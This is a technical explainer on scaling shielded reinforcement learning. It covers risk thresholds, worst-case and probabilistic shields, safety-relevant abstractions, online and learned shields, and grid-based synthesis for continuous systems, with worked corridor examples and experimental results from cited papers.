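# Scaling shielded reinforcement learning beyond gridworlds

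## What a shield computes and why its cost grows with the state space

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to increase its total reward. But the agent learns which actions are harmful by taking them, and a high average reward after training doesn't rule out harmful actions in states it seldom visited.

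A shield sits between the agent and its environment and lets through only actions that pass a safety test. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically how a system can and cannot behave. The test is based on a safety property, a formal statement that something bad never happens, or happens with at most a given probability. Examples are "the tank never overflows" and "a valve, once open, stays open for three seconds." Researchers usually write these properties in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In shield synthesis, an algorithm computes the shield from the property and a model of the environment, normally before training starts. This computation does not depend on how the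 agent learns, so the guarantee holds from the first random move.

### The risk of an action

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Take a corridor two cells high and 40 cells long, with lava below the lower row. A robot starts at the left and earns a reward at the right-hand end. It has two actions:

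- *Right* works nine times in ten. Otherwise the robot slides one cell down, from the upper row to the ledge or from the ledge into the lava.
- *Climb* takes the robot from the ledge to the upper row with probability 0.98 and drops it into the lava with probability 0.02. A wall runs above the upper row, so climbing there leaves the robot where it is.

The safety property is that the robot never enters the lava. The calculation begins with V(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching the lava that any policy could achieve from state s. V is 1 in the lava and 0 in the upper row, where the robot could stay safe by pressing against the wall forever. The best choice on the ledge is to climb, which gives V = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02.

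The risk of an action is then the average of V over the states to which the action may lead, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define risk in this way. For *right* on the ledge it comes to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, and in the upper row to 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.002. (Beside the goal the ledge figure drops to 0.1, since the run ends there.)

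| Robot's position | Risk of *climb* | Risk of *right* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper row | 0 | 0.002 |
| Ledge | 0.02 | 0.118 |

The shield compares each action's risk with a threshold t and blocks any action whose risk exceeds it. With t = 0.05, it blocks only walking along the ledge, and the robot can still reach the goal by the upper row. With t = 0.001, it also blocks *right* in the upper row, so the robot is completely safe but never moves. With t = 0.01, the robot can walk along the upper row, but one move in ten lands it on the ledge, where the risks of both actions exceed the threshold. The robot is then in a stuck state, meaning that the shield blocks every action.

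*Right* in the upper row scores only 0.002 because V is calculated on the optimistic assumption that a robot that slips to the ledge will climb straight back. An agent in the middle of training may not do this.

Many shields also limit the calculation to a lookahead horizon, a fixed number of future steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) give two reasons for this: over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows.

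### Before the agent chooses, or after

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield computes which actions are permitted in the current state and restricts the agent to those. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if its risk exceeds the threshold. The replacement might be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the permitted action that the agent rates highest.

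Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that can accept a mask over its actions. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and even with a fixed policy, but it complicates learning because the environment sometimes responds to the shield's substitute rather than the action the agent chose. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The designer can punish the agent for the action that the shield replaced, or credit that action with the reward that the substitute earned. If the action is credited, the agent may settle on a policy full of unsafe choices that are harmless only because the shield replaces them. Punishment discourages such choices but doesn't rule them out, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

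### Treating the environment as an opponent

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the original shields for reinforcement learning by solving a game without probabilities. In this game, the environment can make any move the model permits, and the system must respond so that nothing unsafe ever happens. The algorithm computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can stay safe whatever moves the environment makes. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system inside that region.

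The worked example is a 100-litre water tank. Inflow runs at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, outflow runs at 0 to 1, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution is a shield that forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit isn't in the specification but comes from planning ahead. Three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 could fill the tank.

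This worst-case reading is too strict for the corridor. An opponent who controls the slips can push the robot off the ledge at will, so the ledge counts as unsafe. The shield must therefore also block *right* in the upper row, which leaves pressing against the wall as the only allowed action. Because a worst-case shield blocks any action with even a tiny chance of eventual disaster, it works well for a water tank with known flow limits but poorly for slippery ground.

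Stochastic games combine probabilistic and worst-case modeling. Slips keep their probabilities, but other actors are assumed to choose the moves that do the most harm. Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a grid with a patrolling adversary and a threshold of zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and continued to avoid the adversary, while the unshielded agent was caught repeatedly throughout training.

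### What a per-step threshold guarantees over a run

A threshold of 1% applies to each action separately, so risk can accumulate over many steps. Suppose the shield permits only actions with risk at most t. Unsafe states have V = 1, so a permitted action leads directly into one with probability at most t. The agent therefore stays safe with probability at least 1 − t, and if it has a permitted action in the next state, the same bound applies again. If this holds at every step, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ.

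*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound under three conditions: the run starts in a state with a permitted action, the agent never meets a stuck state, and it always knows its true state. For 30 steps, the bound is 3% at t = 0.001, 26% at t = 0.01 and 96% at t = 0.1. A 5% bound over 30 steps requires a threshold of about 0.0017. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 63% even at t = 0.001.

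No better proof can tighten the bound in general, because Scarbro and colleagues give a two-state system that reaches it exactly. The bound also doesn't depend on the lookahead horizon, so checking further ahead doesn't improve the worst case, though it may help in a particular system. In the corridor, the actual risk can be close to the bound or far below it. With t = 0.12, the shield permits walking along the ledge because each step has a risk of 0.118, and a robot that does so for 30 steps falls with probability 96%, against a bound of 98%. With t = 0.05, the bound is 79%, but the riskiest permitted behaviour from the upper row ends in the lava only about 5% of the time.

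The condition about stuck states is harder to meet than it looks. Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which a shielded agent is almost certain to enter one, even with perfect knowledge of its state. An agent that estimates its state with a neural network can get stuck in further ways. In practice, tools allow some actions even when none is safe enough. Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least risky actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action within a set margin of the safest one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its theory that a safe action always exists, but uses a similar margin where none does. These rules keep the agent moving, but the safety bound is no longer guaranteed for the run.

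### Thresholds relative to the safest action

A shield can avoid stuck states by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state. The shield of Jansen and colleagues permits an action when δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available, where δ is a parameter between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always meets this condition, so the agent always has at least one permitted action.

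The relative rule does not limit the total risk. If the safest action in some state leads to disaster nine times in ten, the shield permits it, along with any action of comparable risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still violate the property with high probability. They considered an absolute threshold, but noted that it could leave the agent without a move. The relative rule can also be too strict. In the corridor's upper row, the lowest risk is 0 and the risk of *right* is 0.002. No multiple of 0 reaches 0.002, so every δ above zero blocks *right* and the robot stays at the start.

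An ideal shield would make every policy safe over the whole run and leave policies that are already safe unchanged. Worst-case shields do both when the tolerated probability of a safety violation is zero. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) use a five-state example to prove that, for any tolerated probability strictly between zero and one, no shield can do both on every MDP.

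Suppose the agent may violate the safety property with probability at most 50%, and a coin flip sends it into room A or room B, each with one safe action and one fatal one. A policy that picks the fatal action in only one room stays within the limit because it violates the property half the time, but a policy that picks it in both rooms always violates the property. If the agent enters A and picks the fatal action, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in B, which the shield does not observe.

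So a designer has to give up either guaranteed safety or some safe policies. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which adds up the extra risk taken along the observed path, assumes the safest behaviour everywhere else, and intervenes once the total exceeds the budget. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the unseen branches. It is safe, but in their tests it blocked about as much as a worst-case shield. The most useful construction lies between the two. It starts from a shield that permits only the safest actions and adds choices from the agent's recorded histories one at a time, keeping each one only if the whole shield remains safe. In the two-room example, it would allow the fatal action in whichever room came up first in the log and block it in the other.

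Experiments on small models support this. In a power-management problem with a 1% limit on the probability of a violation, a relative shield that compares differences in risk blocked nothing and left that probability at 48%. The history-based shield reduced it to 1% while permitting 79% of the agent's choices. On a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a 20% limit, both the worst-case and history-based shields kept the agent within the limit, but the worst-case shield permitted only 2% of a greedy agent's choices, while the history-based shield permitted 97%.

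*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also bounds the probability of an accident over the whole run. It constructs a modified MDP in which every memoryless policy, one that looks only at the current state, respects the overall limit. Both approaches give the probability of an accident per run, which is the number a user wants. However, the history-based shields need full knowledge of the MDP, and the largest model Heck and colleagues tried them on had about 87,000 states.

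### Three inputs

Every shield described so far depends on three things from outside:

- A model of the dynamics, which gives the possible results of each action. In the corridor these are the slip probabilities.
- A labelling function, which marks each state as safe or unsafe. Here it marks the lava.
- A state translation function, which maps what the agent observes to a state of the model. On a grid it reads off the coordinates.

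An error in any of them carries over to the guarantee. If the real floor causes slips twice as often as in the model, the computed risks are wrong and the shield enforces the wrong threshold. In the game version, a coarse model is acceptable as long as it includes everything the real environment might do. The guarantee no longer holds once the environment does something the model doesn't include.

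On a grid, all three take almost no effort, and software now does much of the remaining work. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy is a Python library that connects the shield-synthesis program Tempest to Gymnasium, an interface that many reinforcement learning packages share. Users previously had to read Tempest's output tables into the training code by hand. With TempestPy, they supply a model, a property and a threshold, and wrap the training environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield.

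Tempest still requires a model of the environment. To make this easier, its developers provide MiniGridSafe, which extends the MiniGrid collection of grid environments with slippery tiles, unreliable actions and adversaries, and automatically generates a model that matches each grid. This match makes the translation function unnecessary. In one demonstration, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a slip probability of 0.1. Averaged over five runs, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both led to high reward early in training and few falls. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. The grids in these demonstrations must be small because Tempest lists every state of the model explicitly, which its developers name as the limit on its use.

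### Counting states

The corridor took only a few lines of arithmetic because all its columns are alike. In general, a program has to compute V for every state. A standard method starts with a value of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then sweeps through all the states repeatedly, recalculating each state's value from those of its successors, until the values converge. The time per sweep and the memory both grow at least in proportion to the number of states.

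Each feature added to the scene multiplies the number of states. The corridor has 80 cells, so a second robot that moves independently makes 80 × 80 = 6,400 combinations of positions, and a third makes 512,000. If each of the 40 columns also has a coin, each coin doubles the count because it can be present or taken. Together, the coins multiply the number of states by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

Continuous quantities make the state space even larger. A position or speed can take infinitely many values, so the simplest approach divides its range into bins. Using b bins in each of d dimensions gives bᵈ cells. For a simple balancing device, ten bins each for position, speed, angle and rate of turn give 10,000 cells, which any laptop can handle. Ten bins in each of 17 dimensions give 10¹⁷ cells, which would take up 100,000 terabytes at one byte per cell. Halving the bin width in every dimension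 would multiply that count by 131,072.

Faster hardware does little against this growth. Jansen and colleagues estimate that the full model of a single Pac-Man maze has roughly 10⁵⁰ states. Most of those states differ only in which dots the player has eaten, and the dots do not affect whether a ghost catches the player. A safety-relevant abstraction, a smaller model that keeps only the parts of the state that the safety property depends on, can therefore leave the dots out.

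## Keeping only the state that safety depends on

The shield's state can leave out the coins in the corridor, just as it can leave out Pac-Man's dots. Whether the robot reaches the lava depends on its cell, its action and the slip probabilities, and the coins don't affect any of these. A shield for the corridor with 40 coins can therefore use just the original 80 cells as its states. The agent still learns from the full state, because its reward depends on the coins.

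A designer builds a safety-relevant abstraction in four steps:

1. Keep the variables that the safety property mentions, and any others that influence how those variables change.
2. Over-approximate the rest. If a dropped variable could affect what happens next, the small model must allow every outcome that any of its values would produce.
3. Synthesise the shield on the small model.
4. While the agent runs, translate each observation into a state of the small model and permit the actions that are safe there.

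The computation needed for synthesis then depends only on the small model, which can be finite even if the real system has infinitely many states. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues trained an agent on raw screen images, while its shield received only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. They took these values from the emulator's internal state, so they did not need to detect them in the images.

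### When safety in the small model carries over

The small model must allow everything the real system can do. Let f be the function that gives each real state its label in the small model. For every run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … that the real system can produce, the small model must allow the translated run f(s₀), a₀, f(s₁), a₁, …. The labels must also separate unsafe states from safe ones. A shield that keeps every run of the small model safe then keeps every real run safe, because each real run translates into a run of the small model that the shield keeps safe.

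The small model may also allow runs that never happen in reality. These runs don't make the shield less safe, but they make it block more actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if it could lead to an unavoidable chance of a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction, which may not be the real environment.

If the condition fails, the protection can disappear all at once. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the system wins if the environment makes a move that the abstraction rules out, so the shield then permits every action.

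Their self-driving car example shows how little information a shield can need. The car learns to drive clockwise around a block in an arena of 480 by 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The agent receives four variables: the car's two coordinates and the cosine and sine of its heading. The shield receives only which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. A table of every pixel with every 7.5-degree heading would have about 11 million entries, but synthesizing the shield from this coarse input took 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

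A car that turns 7.5 degrees every 3 pixels follows a circle with a radius of about 23 pixels. If it is driving straight at a wall, a quarter turn brings it about 23 pixels closer, so starting the turn 60 pixels away leaves plenty of room. This is true anywhere along the wall, so the shield doesn't need the coordinates.

Now suppose the car can accelerate to 9 pixels per step with the same limit on turning, and the designer leaves speed out of the model. The turning radius grows to about 69 pixels, so a fast car driving straight at the wall triggers the 60-pixel signal too late to turn away. Synthesis still succeeds because every car in the model is slow, and the resulting shield lets the fast car crash.

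The designer can fix this by adding speed to the model, but that multiplies the number of states. Alternatively, the designer can leave speed out and assume every car moves at 9 pixels per step, with a warning distance of, say, 90 pixels. This keeps the model small and the shield sound, but the shield also turns slow cars away from walls they could safely approach. So a designer may leave out a variable that affects safety, as long as the model allows for its worst value.

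### Probabilities and the lookahead horizon

A worst-case shield needs a complete list of possible outcomes. A probabilistic shield also needs the right probabilities, so dropping variables is riskier. Suppose the coins are heavy, and a robot carrying them slips twice as often. The 80-cell model still lists every possible move, so a worst-case shield remains sound. But the risk of walking along the ledge with the coins is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.216. The model gives 0.118, so a shield with a threshold of 0.12 would permit the walk.

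The probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues apply to an agent that shares a map with other moving actors, such as Pac-Man's ghosts. The model keeps everyone's positions and drops everything to do with reward. Each adversary moves according to fixed probabilities, which the designer can estimate by watching it, possibly on a smaller map. The algorithm then computes risk over a lookahead horizon of k steps by working backwards from the last one:

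V₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

Vₖ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The risk of an action is the same weighted average as before, with Vₖ₋₁ in place of V.

The computed risk covers only the next k steps. In the corridor's upper row, *right* has a risk of 0 with a horizon of one step, because no single move from there ends in the lava. With two steps the risk is 0.002, and longer horizons don't change it. On other maps, a 12-step dead end with a ghost behind the agent may look harmless at a horizon of 10, and by the time the shield detects the risk, every action may be bad.

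Even with a short horizon, an offline shield needs a value for every action in every state. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours on a standard laptop to compute these values for a horizon of 10, even though they analysed one adversary at a time and combined the results during play.

### Analysing only the next decision

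Online shielding avoids the full table by computing risks during the run, and only for decisions that the agent may soon face. It suits agents that decide now and then. A service robot that has entered a corridor has nothing to decide until the next junction, and Könighofer and colleagues use that time as follows:

1. When the agent enters a corridor, the program works out where the other actors could be by the time it reaches the junction, and with what probability.
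2. From each of these situations, it builds a small MDP covering the next h turns.
3. For each exit from the junction, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation within those turns, averaged over the possible situations.
4. At the junction, the shield blocks the exits that are too risky. If an adversary has chosen its route in the meantime and there is time left, the program recomputes the risks from the new situation.

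The threshold can be relative or absolute, with the safest exit as the fallback.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this approach on a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The safety property is that the heads never collide and the agent's snake never runs into a body, including its own. The shield's model therefore stores where the snakes are and leaves out the apples. Each crossing is a decision point in the model.

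They timed 200 shield computations, with snakes of length 10 and 15 and horizons from 10 to 29. Up to a horizon of 17, every computation took less than a second. At 20, the average was below a second and the worst case about 3 seconds. Close to 30, the average exceeded 10 seconds and the worst cases took minutes. The time grows exponentially with the horizon but only slightly with the length of the snake, even though longer snakes have exponentially more possible shapes.

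The comparison with six hours offline is loose, because the games differ and the online computation repeats at every decision. At one second each, 21,600 decisions would take six hours, and a long training run can easily exceed that number. The clearer advantage of the online method is that it doesn't compute or store values for positions that never come up.

The time a single computation takes has no upper limit, so the agent needs a safe way to wait. The method also fails if the agent must make a decision at every step, because that leaves no spare time for computation and the small MDPs grow too fast. This rules out most video games and robot controllers.

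With a horizon of 15, a simple shielded learning agent lost no training games to collisions. Könighofer and colleagues then played 100 games with each trained agent, keeping the shield on for the one trained with it. The shielded agent won 96 games and the unshielded agent won 54. Part of that gap comes from the set-up. The agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so without a shield it could not perceive the other snake.

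A fairer test used neural-network agents that received the whole map and trained for 270,000 steps. Some trained with an informed shield, which also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. One agent earned its largest reward for winning by any means, which encouraged it to take risks near the other snake. The table shows its results over 1,000 games without a shield and with one that blocks actions whose risk is above 0.01.

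| Shield during training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Informed, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Informed, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, all four agents play about equally well and never lose to a collision. With the shield off, the agent that trained without one is clearly the best, because it experienced collisions during training. Punishing the other agents for blocked actions closes only part of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the punished move comes several steps before the crash, which makes it harder to learn which moves to avoid. Like the original shields, this one has to stay on after training.

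### Learning the small model from experience

So far, someone has had to write the model by hand. The most limited way to use data is to keep a known structure and estimate only its probabilities. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) does this for traffic lights. Its model counts the cars queueing on each road, treats all queues above a cut-off as equal, and starts with every change equally likely. During operation, the program counts the changes that occur, updates the probabilities and recomputes the shield at regular intervals. But this shield minimises an average penalty, such as one for unbalanced queues, so it gives no bound on the probability of an accident.

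Automata learning goes further and infers the states as well. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues start with a shield that permits everything and record the agent's runs. They reduce each recorded state to a hand-chosen observation, which in their grids is the terrain underfoot and the directions of any neighbouring pits. They then arrange the reduced runs in a tree, merge branches whose continuations show no statistically significant difference, and compute a shield for the next round from the resulting small MDP.

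If the agent has never tried an action in some state, the outcome is unknown. Tappler and colleagues treat such an action as harmless during training, since the agent would otherwise never explore, but as a violation in the final shield.

The experiments used 24 slippery grids, three layouts in eight sizes each, with 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes and a horizon of only two steps. The shield's benefit depended on the layout. In the zigzag grids, where the direct route passes pits on slippery tiles, the shield made little difference in the three smallest sizes. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents could not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. In a layout where the best paths ran further from the pits, shielded and unshielded agents performed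 almost identically. The number of falls in the largest zigzag grid varied widely between shielded runs until the end of training, possibly because some of the learned models missed information that mattered for safety.

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn a worst-case model instead of a probabilistic one. They assume that the agent's action and the environment's move together determine what happens next. The standard merging algorithm merges any two states unless the data show that they differ, so early in training it makes harmless actions look dangerous. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if they share a long enough stretch of matching behaviour. Merging lets the shield block an action that the agent has never tried in a given state, if that action proved unsafe in a similar state.

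Waga and colleagues trained 30 controllers per method on each of seven benchmarks, two of which use camera images as input. In CarRacing, the agent sees a 96-by-96-pixel image. The shield receives only whether the car is on the road, on the grass or outside the arena, and whether the road ahead bends left, right or runs straight, all read from the colours of certain pixels. The car spun off the road in about 77% fewer training episodes than with no shield, and about 70% fewer than with an earlier method that learns an MDP directly on the observations, without merging. However, they had fixed the course and removed randomness that the shield could not observe.

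In a 5-by-5 grid with a second, randomly moving robot, the gain was much smaller. Episodes with a collision fell from about 6,996 to 5,623, but the final controllers were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. Blocking by analogy had probably kept the agent from some useful exploration. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%.

Waga and colleagues also tried a version of the 480-by-480-pixel car. Their shield received the car's coarse position, its heading as one of eight directions, and whether it had just hit a wall. Learning the model and using the shield added 153.7 minutes to training, the largest overhead of the seven. Turning the handwritten model into a shield had taken 2 seconds.

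When the model is learned, the shield can't guarantee safety from the first move, because it learns what is dangerous from accidents. Waga and colleagues prove that their shield is safe if the learned model meets the usual condition of allowing everything the real system does. But the algorithm can't detect when the model meets this condition, and the shield itself prevents the agent from collecting some of the data needed to meet it. Their theory guarantees safety only in the limit, provided that the agent eventually tries every permitted action and that episodes are long enough to reach every state.

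### Proving safety with estimated probabilities

Another difficulty is that an estimated probability doesn't show how much data it is based on. Ten slips in 100 attempts and 1,000 slips in 10,000 both give an estimated slip probability of 0.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18 for the smaller sample and from 0.094 to 0.106 for the larger.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the whole interval. Their model is a robust MDP, which gives a set of possible probabilities for each action in each state. An imaginary opponent picks the worst ones:

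V(s) = min over actions a, max over P in the set for (s, a), of Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

If climbing from the corridor's ledge is known to have a risk of 0.02, the worst-case risk of walking along it falls from about 0.19 after 100 samples to 0.124 after 10,000, compared with a true value of 0.118. The shield therefore becomes more permissive as it gets more data.

The shield limits the probability of a violation over the whole run to p, as *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does when the probabilities are known. The run starts with a risk budget of p, and with each action the agent must declare how much budget each possible next state will receive. The average of these amounts, under the worst probabilities in the set, must not exceed the remaining budget. Each state's amount must be at least the lowest violation probability achievable from that state.

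In the two-room example with a 50% limit, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to room A and 0 to room B before the coin lands, which allows the fatal action in A but not in B. The shield no longer depends on a guess about what the agent would have done in the other room. If the data only narrow the chance of landing in A to between 0.45 and 0.55, the budget for A falls to 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91, so the agent may take the fatal action there at most 91% of the time.

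Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit on the true system, as long as the true probabilities lie inside the learned sets. In their experiments, all the sets together contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. The proof also covers a shield computed on a finite abstraction and deployed on a larger, even infinite, system. They also prove that shielding loses almost no reward compared with the best policy that is safe for every model in the learned set, but this requires the much stronger assumption that each history of the small model corresponds to exactly one history of the real system. This assumption always holds if the designer drops nothing from the state, but it may well fail for a real abstraction.

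The experiments cover two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with coloured bombs and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could construct them. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. With more samples, rewards approached those of a shield computed from the true probabilities. Shields computed from point estimates often earned high rewards on small and moderate samples but frequently missed the safety level. Each safety measurement uses 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to check a probability closely, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee.

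No amount of sampling can show that an outcome is impossible, so the designer must either specify in advance which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for every transition that does. Suppose that minimum is 1% and an action has always led to the same state. Ruling out a hidden second outcome at 95% confidence then takes about 370 samples, or about 1,740 if the same confidence has to cover a million transitions at once. Covering more transitions therefore adds relatively few samples per action, but every action in every state needs its own samples. Many of those actions are dangerous, so the data have to come from a simulator or from earlier accidents.

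## Shields for continuous state spaces: grids, coordinate changes and symbolic constraints

Leaving variables out doesn't make a model finite if the remaining variables are continuous. Whether a car can stop before it reaches a wall depends on its distance from the wall and on its speed, so the shield needs both.

### Cutting the state space into cells

The usual solution is to cut the state space into finitely many cells and solve a worst-case game on them:

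1. Divide the range of each variable into intervals, so that the state space becomes a grid of boxes.
2. For each cell and action, list every cell that the system could reach by its next decision, starting from any point in the cell.
3. Mark every cell that contains an unsafe state.
4. Mark every other cell in which each action could lead to a marked cell. Repeat this step until it marks nothing new.

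The unmarked cells are the game's winning region, and the shield permits an action if all the cells it could lead to are unmarked.

Treating a whole cell as one state means that, at every turn, the opponent in this game can place the system anywhere in its current cell, including points that the real system couldn't have reached.

Suppose the car makes one decision per second and braking reduces its speed by 2 m/s each second. From 8 m/s it travels 7, 5, 3 and 1 metres in successive seconds, so it stops after 16 metres. Suppose also that the grid has one cell for a stopped car, one for speeds up to 4 m/s and one for speeds from 4 to 8 m/s. A car that brakes from 8 to 6 m/s stays in the fastest cell, so the opponent can put it back at 8 m/s. In the game, the car never slows down, so it hits the wall from any distance. The slower cell has the same problem, because a car that brakes from 4 to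 2 m/s stays in it. The algorithm therefore marks every cell in which the car is moving as unsafe, and the shield never lets the car start.

If the speed cells are 2 m/s wide, each second of braking moves the car down by one cell, and the game has a solution. The distance cells still make the shield somewhat more cautious than necessary. If they are 5 metres wide, the opponent can move the car to the near edge of its cell after every step, so in the game a car in the fastest cell needs 25 metres to stop. With 1-metre cells it needs 16 metres, which is the true stopping distance.

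More frequent decisions require smaller cells. At ten decisions per second, each step of braking removes only 0.2 m/s, so the speed cells can't be wider than that. Stopping from 40 m/s then takes 200 steps, and distance cells of 10 cm can add up to 20 metres of rounding. On a 500-metre road, this grid has a million cells. Adding the speed of a car in front raises that to 200 million, and adding the distance and speed of another car raises it to 2 × 10¹⁴. The number of cells still grows as bᵈ, but the dynamics now set a minimum for b.

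### Finding reachable cells by simulation

Step 2 is the hardest because, for systems with complicated dynamics, no algorithm can always decide whether one cell can reach another. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) approximates the answer by simulation. The method takes n evenly spaced points per dimension in each cell, simulates every action from each point until the next decision, and records the cells where the simulations end.

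Brorholt and colleagues' main example is a bouncing ball, whose state consists of its height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball downwards, which works only if it is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce removes a random 3% to 15% of the ball's speed. The safety property is that the ball never comes to rest. The table compares simulation with JuliaReach, a program that computes an over-approximation of the reachable states. Brorholt and colleagues tested the sampled shields for a million episodes on an agent that acts at random.

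| How reachable cells were found | Cells | Time | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, n = 2 | 900,000 | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| Simulation, n = 4 | 900,000 | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| Simulation, n = 4 | 3.6 million | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach | 3.6 million | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

JuliaReach could not find a shield on the grid of 900,000 cells. On the finer grid, it took over 24 hours at a less precise setting and still marked the starting state as unsafe.

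Simulation is much faster, but it can miss reachable cells, so the proof no longer applies and only the test results support the shield. Brorholt and colleagues used a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and so wouldn't challenge the shield. But this also limits the test, because a random agent, unlike one penalized for each hit, has no reason to stay near the edge of the safe region, where a missing transition matters most.

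Missed transitions can also hide that a grid is too coarse. Another model is a boost converter, a circuit that raises 10 volts to 15. On its coarsest grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield with no unsafe run in the test. Sampling three or four points revealed more transitions, and the algorithm then marked the starting state as unsafe.

In a cruise-control model, where a car must follow another closely without crashing, an agent trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for an agent that received the shield only after training. The second agent probably did worse because the shield kept overriding behavior the agent had already learned.

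Halving the cell width multiplied the cruise-control grid by eight, from 190,000 to 1.5 million cells, which implies three continuous dimensions. The industrial oil pump has the most dimensions of the models, but its grid only quadrupled, so the extra dimensions are probably discrete, such as whether the pump is running. The pump's shield took 5 hours and 23 minutes to compute with n = 4.

### Choosing coordinates that fit the dynamics

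A grid works badly when the system moves diagonally across its cells. For the braking car, a better coordinate is the slack, the distance that would remain if the car braked to a stop now:

slack = distance − speed² / 4

Braking doesn't change the slack. Suppose the grid uses slack and speed, with the same two speed cells that made every moving car unsafe before. The opponent can still keep the car in the faster cell forever, but it can't reduce the slack, so the car never reaches the wall. Every cell with non-negative slack is now safe, and a car at 8 m/s again needs exactly 16 metres.

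In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a general method. To find which cells are reachable from a cell in the new coordinates, the algorithm converts the cell's points to the original coordinates, applies the dynamics and converts the results back. They prove that the resulting shield is also safe in the original system if the list of reachable cells is complete. Their implementation finds these cells by sampling, as before, so the proof doesn't fully apply in practice. They also check safety only at decision times, so they could miss a violation between decisions.

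| System | Original coordinates | Cells and time | New coordinates | Cells and time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Horizontal and vertical position | 176,400; 2 min 41 s | Angle and radius | 27,300; 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Height and velocity | 520,000; 19 min | Energy and velocity | 650; 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle and rate of turn | 900; 0.51 s | Angle and distance from a fitted curve | 400; 0.24 s |

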